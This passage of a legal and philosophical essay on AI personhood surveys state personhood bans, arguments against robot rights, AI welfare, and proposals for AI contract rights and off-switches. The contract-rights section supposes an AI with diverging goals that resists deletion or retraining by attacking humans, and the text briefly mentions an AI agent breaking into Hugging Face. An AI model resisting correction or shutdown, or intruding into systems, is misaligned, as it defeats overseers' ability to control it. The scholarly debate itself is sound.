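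Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system's part in an accident. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, on foreseeability, and on the fault of "any other person or entity". The maker of the delivery robot may therefore still defeat a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the accident. AB 316 removes a possible shield without narrowing the responsibility gap. The phrase "person or entity" might even let a maker blame an LLC of the kind Bayern describes, if one ran the robot, since an LLC is plainly an entity. A court would probably treat this as the forbidden defence under another name, but the text does not settle the question.

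### State bans on AI personhood

Other states have legislated against personhood itself. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, and four states have enacted them. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023) and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

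Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring some of his ideas back. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and a lawsuit by the Nonhuman Rights Project against Utah's law, as pending in June 2026.

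Only some of these legislators shared Pasquale's reason. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Washington's bill responded to a vote that gave a river legal rights, and it bans personhood for weather and atmospheric gases as well as AI. The sponsor of Ohio's bill appealed to the belief that only humans bear God's image.

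*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that a ban on personhood does not make companies any more accountable. This is largely right. In Tennessee the pedestrian cannot sue the delivery robot and must prove a case against its maker under the same rules as before. The ban has some value because it stops a judge from treating the robot as a separate culprit, but Banteka's findings suggest that few judges would have done so.

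The bans may also fail to cover companies run by software. Idaho's statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, denies personhood to artificial intelligence but preserves the status of any corporation or "other legal or business entity" that the state recognised before July 2022. If that wording protects types of entity, not just companies that already existed, someone could still form an Idaho LLC and try to put a program in control of it.

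## Why Pasquale and his co-authors reject rights for robots

A right protects its holder or lets it do something, while a liability exposes its holder to a claim. A robot liable for damages would need a right to own the money to pay them, but otherwise a legislature could grant rights and impose liabilities separately. It could make a delivery robot liable for a pedestrian's injuries without protecting the robot from vandals, or it could forbid anyone to smash the robot while keeping its owner liable for everything it does. Someone could therefore accept Pasquale's argument about liability shields and still think that robots should have rights of some other kind.

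The philosopher David Gunkel has argued for years that the possibility of robot rights deserves serious attention. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* (2020), he uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into claims, privileges, powers and immunities. A claim would oblige other people not to damage a delivery robot, and a privilege would leave it free to use the pavement. A power would let it change legal relations, for example by making a contract, and an immunity would stop others from changing its legal position. Virginia has already granted some of these rights. *The Virginia Incident* (2022) describes a 2017 law that gave delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gunkel cites the law to show that robot rights need not be human rights, though he accepts that Virginia's legislators were not trying to settle the moral standing of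 robots.

### Who made which argument

Pasquale makes his fullest argument against robot rights in an April 2024 paper he wrote with cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and design researcher Jelle van Dijk for the journal *First Monday*. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights, that the harm machines do to people calls for limits on machines, and that robot rights would work like corporate rights.

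Birhane and van Dijk had already argued the points about the nature of machines and about present harms in *Robot Rights?* (2020), without Pasquale. The comparison with corporate rights appeared in *Debunking Robot Rights* (2021), a conference draft by all three, and is probably Pasquale's contribution, since he is the only lawyer among them. His own writing on the attribution principle is about who is responsible for a machine, and it would hold even if the philosophical argument about machines failed.

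The draft and the published paper also differ on how rights would help companies. In 2021 the three warned that rights could absolve companies of responsibility because people associate rights with responsibility. On this reasoning, a robot with rights would also take the blame, as in the liability shield argument. In 2024 Birhane and colleagues feared that companies would program their technology "to claim rights to be left alone by the state". Such a right is a separate danger because it could protect a company from regulators even if the company remained fully liable to its victims.

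### Machines as part of human activity

Birhane and van Dijk reject the premise of the usual argument for robot rights, which is that a mind is a kind of software running on a physical body. They don't dispute that if this were true, engineers could in principle build a mind, and nobody would have a good reason to deny it the rights that people have.

In their embodied view, a mind is inseparable from a living body that has to sustain itself. Such a body perceives the world in terms of what it can do there, so a skateboarder and a homeless person see the same park bench differently. People also learn what things mean from the practices they share with others. Tools are part of this activity. A blind person's cane extends the reach of the body, and it would be odd to ask whether the cane has interests. Birhane and van Dijk think a robot is a more complicated tool, so denying it rights wrongs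 nobody. They also reject Joanna Bryson's earlier suggestion that robots should be slaves, because a slave is a human being whom others use as a machine.

The argument fails as a claim about law because Virginia has given robots rights, and companies and rivers have them too. The warning about corporate rights would also be pointless if neither courts nor legislatures could give rights to robots. The argument makes better sense as a claim about moral rights, namely that a robot has no interests its owner could violate.

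Gunkel objects that supporters and opponents of electronic persons both assume everything is either a person or property, a division he considers arguably arbitrary and specific to certain cultures. He also points out that people once used such divisions to deny rights to slaves, women and children. Birhane and van Dijk answer that adding robots to that list demeans the people on it, because they were wronged by being treated as instruments.

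They are right about the list, but that does not justify the division into two categories. Animals already fall between the two in many countries, where an owner may sell a dog but not torture it. A robot could too. Gunkel does not show that it should, and he admits that he cannot say whether any robot ought to have rights.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his co-author Mara Garza offered a more direct challenge in 2015, which Schwitzgebel (2023) restates in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*. They argue that if two beings deserve different moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain it. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. Birhane and van Dijk can answer that a chatbot does differ in a relevant way, because it has no living body to maintain.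 But Schwitzgebel and Garza need only one possible AI without such a difference, which could be an artificial organism with a body and needs. Birhane and van Dijk doubt that anything like it will ever exist. They then rely on their argument about harm, adding that if they are wrong, their disbelief will still have done less harm than other people's optimism about sentient machines.

### Caution without rights

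Other researchers would rather plan for the possibility that machines can suffer. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Butlin and colleagues (2024) see a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have robust agency, either of which might make them matter morally. They do not claim that any current system has either trait. They point out that people could err by mistreating systems that matter or by caring for systems that don't. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

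None of these steps gives an AI system a legal right. Many countries protect animals through welfare laws without making them persons, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* mentions AI welfare laws as one option. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban is a company rule for users and gives the models no right they could enforce in court.

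Pasquale could accept protections of this kind without giving up much of his case. He would find it harder to accept the argument in *Does AI Have Rights?* (Sunstein, 2026) that an AI able to experience emotions such as distress or joy would have moral rights and should have legal ones too. But not all opponents of AI personhood share the embodied view. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, but it does not rule out artificial consciousness. This position is easier to defend than the claim that no machine could ever have rights, and it leads to the same policy for present systems.

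### Harm to people now

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, described how a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road and onto the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk think asking about the robot's right to use the pavement in such a case is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". A company had taken over public space for profit, and a disabled woman could not move freely. Their case also shows a drawback of Virginia's law that Gunkel leaves out when he uses it, which is that a robot's right to use the pavement gives its operator a delivery route and does nothing for the robot. A pedestrian's responsibilities might require the robot to make way, though somebody would still have to enforce them.

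Birhane and van Dijk give other examples of harm, including biased predictions of who will commit crimes, robot vacuum cleaners that map people's homes, and low pay for the workers who label the data AI systems depend on. In the 2024 paper, Birhane and colleagues call robot rights a "smoke screen" that lets theorists fantasise about sentient machines while existing machines do damage.

But concern for machines need not come at the expense of people. A city can keep delivery robots off its ramps and a company can stop its users from tormenting a chatbot, without either measure interfering with the other. The smoke-screen argument requires evidence that concern for machines displaces concern for people.

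*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) looked for an imbalance between research on the rights and moral status of AI and research on reducing algorithmic bias. The last two rows of the table come from dividing the paper's totals.

| | Rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
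| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides conclude that AI ethics has a "blind spot" for present harms, because scholars write as much about the moral status of machines as about bias. But funders and policymakers give much more attention to bias, which is roughly what Birhane and van Dijk would want. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the suggestion elsewhere in the same paper that research on harm to people is comparatively underfunded. Karthikeyan and Boudourides expressly deny that work on one subject must displace work on the other, and their totals could not prove that it does. A researcher testing the smoke-screen argument would need to find out whether legislators or funders dropped measures against bias because they became interested in robot rights.

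### The analogy with corporate rights

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale warn against robot rights by comparing them to corporate rights, which they think have mainly given capital more influence over politics and law at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) makes the same comparison.

For voters, the usual example is *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. Federal law prohibited companies and unions from spending their general funds on broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The US Supreme Court struck down the prohibition by five votes to four, holding that the government may not restrict independent political spending just because the speaker is a corporation. Companies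 still may not donate directly to federal candidates. Critics argue that the decision lets wealthy organisations drown out ordinary voters. Defenders reply that people should not lose their freedom of speech when they act together through a company.

The introduction of the 2024 paper uses gun owners' rights as an example, and neither it nor the abstract names *Citizens United*. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale accuse the Supreme Court of straining the Second Amendment to put gun owners' rights above public safety, and they fear that judges could one day protect harmful robots in the same way. The example fits their argument poorly, because under American law the right belongs to the gun's owner. It gives reason to worry about the rights of people who own dangerous technology, whether or not the technology itself has rights.

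AI companies already rely on free speech in court without claiming that their products are persons. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe a lawsuit by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument in May 2025. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in a case about a teenager's suicide, and xAI has told a federal court in Colorado that its Grok chatbot's outputs are protected speech. Companies outside the AI industry use similar arguments against rules on labelling, marketing and licensing, according to *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023).

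People could still make all these arguments if robot rights were banned. Pasquale addressed part of the problem in *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression*, an essay he wrote alone and the Knight First Amendment Institute published. He drew on Heather Whitney's argument that today's online platforms are unlike the media organisations in the leading free-speech cases, and he favoured making platforms responsible for more of what they carry.

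Giving robots their own rights would still make matters worse, because companies would gain one more argument. Salib reports that the legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think nothing in existing law "rules out" free-speech rights for sufficiently complex AIs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects that lawyers could use the precedents on corporate rights to argue for AI personhood.

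Some robot rights might instead restrain companies. Gunkel mentions a proposal by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan to give home assistants such as Alexa a right to privacy, which would protect the family's data. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also defends AI rights as a counterweight to corporate power over AI systems. The effect of such a right would depend largely on who enforced it. If Amazon acted on Alexa's behalf, it would have little reason to enforce Alexa's privacy against itself. A legislature could more simply give the right to the family.

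### Contract rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also compare AI systems with companies but reach the opposite conclusion. They want future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as companies can. They argue for these rights on grounds of human safety, regardless of whether the systems are conscious.

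Suppose a company discovers that such a system has goals that differ from the company's. The company will want to delete or retrain it, and the system, expecting this, has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The invented figures below show how contracts could change this. Each pair gives an outcome's value to the humans, then to the AI.

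| Outcome | Without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3, 3 | 9, 9 |
| Only the humans attack | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without contracts, either side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, because attacking yields 5 and peace yields 3. With contracts, peace also brings the profits of future trade. The AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use as it likes, with many more such bargains to follow. Peace would then yield 9, while attacking a peaceful opponent would still yield 5. An AI that expects an attack would still do better to attack (1 rather than 0), so in this example trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Each side must also trust the other to keep trading.

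Salib and Goldstein consider a bare right not to be shut down less useful, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would benefit the AI only by making humans worse off. Threats alone would not work either, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. If the system owned property, a court could fine it. That answers Pasquale's remark that nobody knows how to punish a machine, provided the machine cares about keeping what it owns.

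Their proposal also weakens the analogy with corporate power. An AI that could trade with anyone willing would sometimes act against the wishes of the company that built it, so the company would lose some control over it. In 2024 Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale dismissed the fully autonomous intelligent machine as "a sci-fi fantasy" for the foreseeable future. That claim is harder to defend now that the OpenAI agent has broken into Hugging Face.

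The history of corporate rights gives Pasquale a better reply. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AI are "probably superfluous", and a legislature could leave them out. But according to Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, the American judge who called a company an "artificial being" also said that creating one did not mean giving it political rights. Courts later gave companies such rights anyway, in *Citizens United* and similar cases. American legislators can decide whether an AI may sign contracts, but judges decide which constitutional rights follow, and no ordinary statute can overrule them.

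### Rights and the off-switch

Several prominent figures in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, fear that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that rights would not prevent this. They see no difficulty with an AI that has only a company's legal status, since a state can dissolve the companies it creates. The harder case is a future AI that the law recognises as a natural person, as it does human beings, and that has a right to go on existing. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

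Alexander and Simon's solution depends on the difference between suspending an AI and destroying it. If engineers stop an AI but keep its weights and state, they can restart it later, and it experiences nothing in the meantime. Alexander and Simon conclude that suspension restricts the AI's liberty without ending its existence. Human rights law allows states to restrict liberty for public safety, as in quarantine or pre-trial detention. Anthropic has shown that storing old models is feasible by promising to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists.

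Under their scheme, a trusted AI without personhood would watch for signs of danger and immediately suspend a risky system. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. If the suspension continued, the government would have to justify it at regular reviews, because an indefinite suspension amounts to deletion. Permanent deletion would be possible, if at all, only after something like a criminal trial.

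Suspending an AI before its hearing is a good answer to the fear that rights would make an off-switch illegal. It does less to answer Pasquale's fear that companies would use their machines' rights against regulators. Each AI person could choose an agent in advance to represent it while suspended, and a company could train its models to choose the company's lawyers. If a regulator took a profitable chatbot offline, those lawyers could invoke the chatbot's rights at every review to get it back into service. A legislature could bar an AI's maker from choosing or paying the agent, but the maker would still have shaped the preferences the agent had to represent.
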